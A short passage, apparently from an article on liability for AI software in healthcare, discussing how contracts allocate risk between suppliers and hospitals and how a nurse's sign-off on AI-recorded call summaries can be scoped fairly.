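Contracts can help, and the National Commission recommended that makers and healthcare providers agree in writing who delivers each risk control, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. HTN adds that this is partly meant to keep frontline staff from bearing full responsibility after deployment. But a contract mainly settles whether the supplier or the hospital pays. It can't remove the patient's claim against the hospital, and it doesn't protect a nurse from an unfair investigation.

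The hospital can further help the nurse by writing down what her review covers. If she reads only summaries, her signature should confirm only that the outcome follows from the recorded answers. The clinical safety officer and the supplier would then be responsible for whether the software recorded those answers accurately, because they can test it and listen to the calls. If the hospital wants the nurse to confirm their accuracy too, it has to give her the recording, time to listen to it and the authority to overrule the software.
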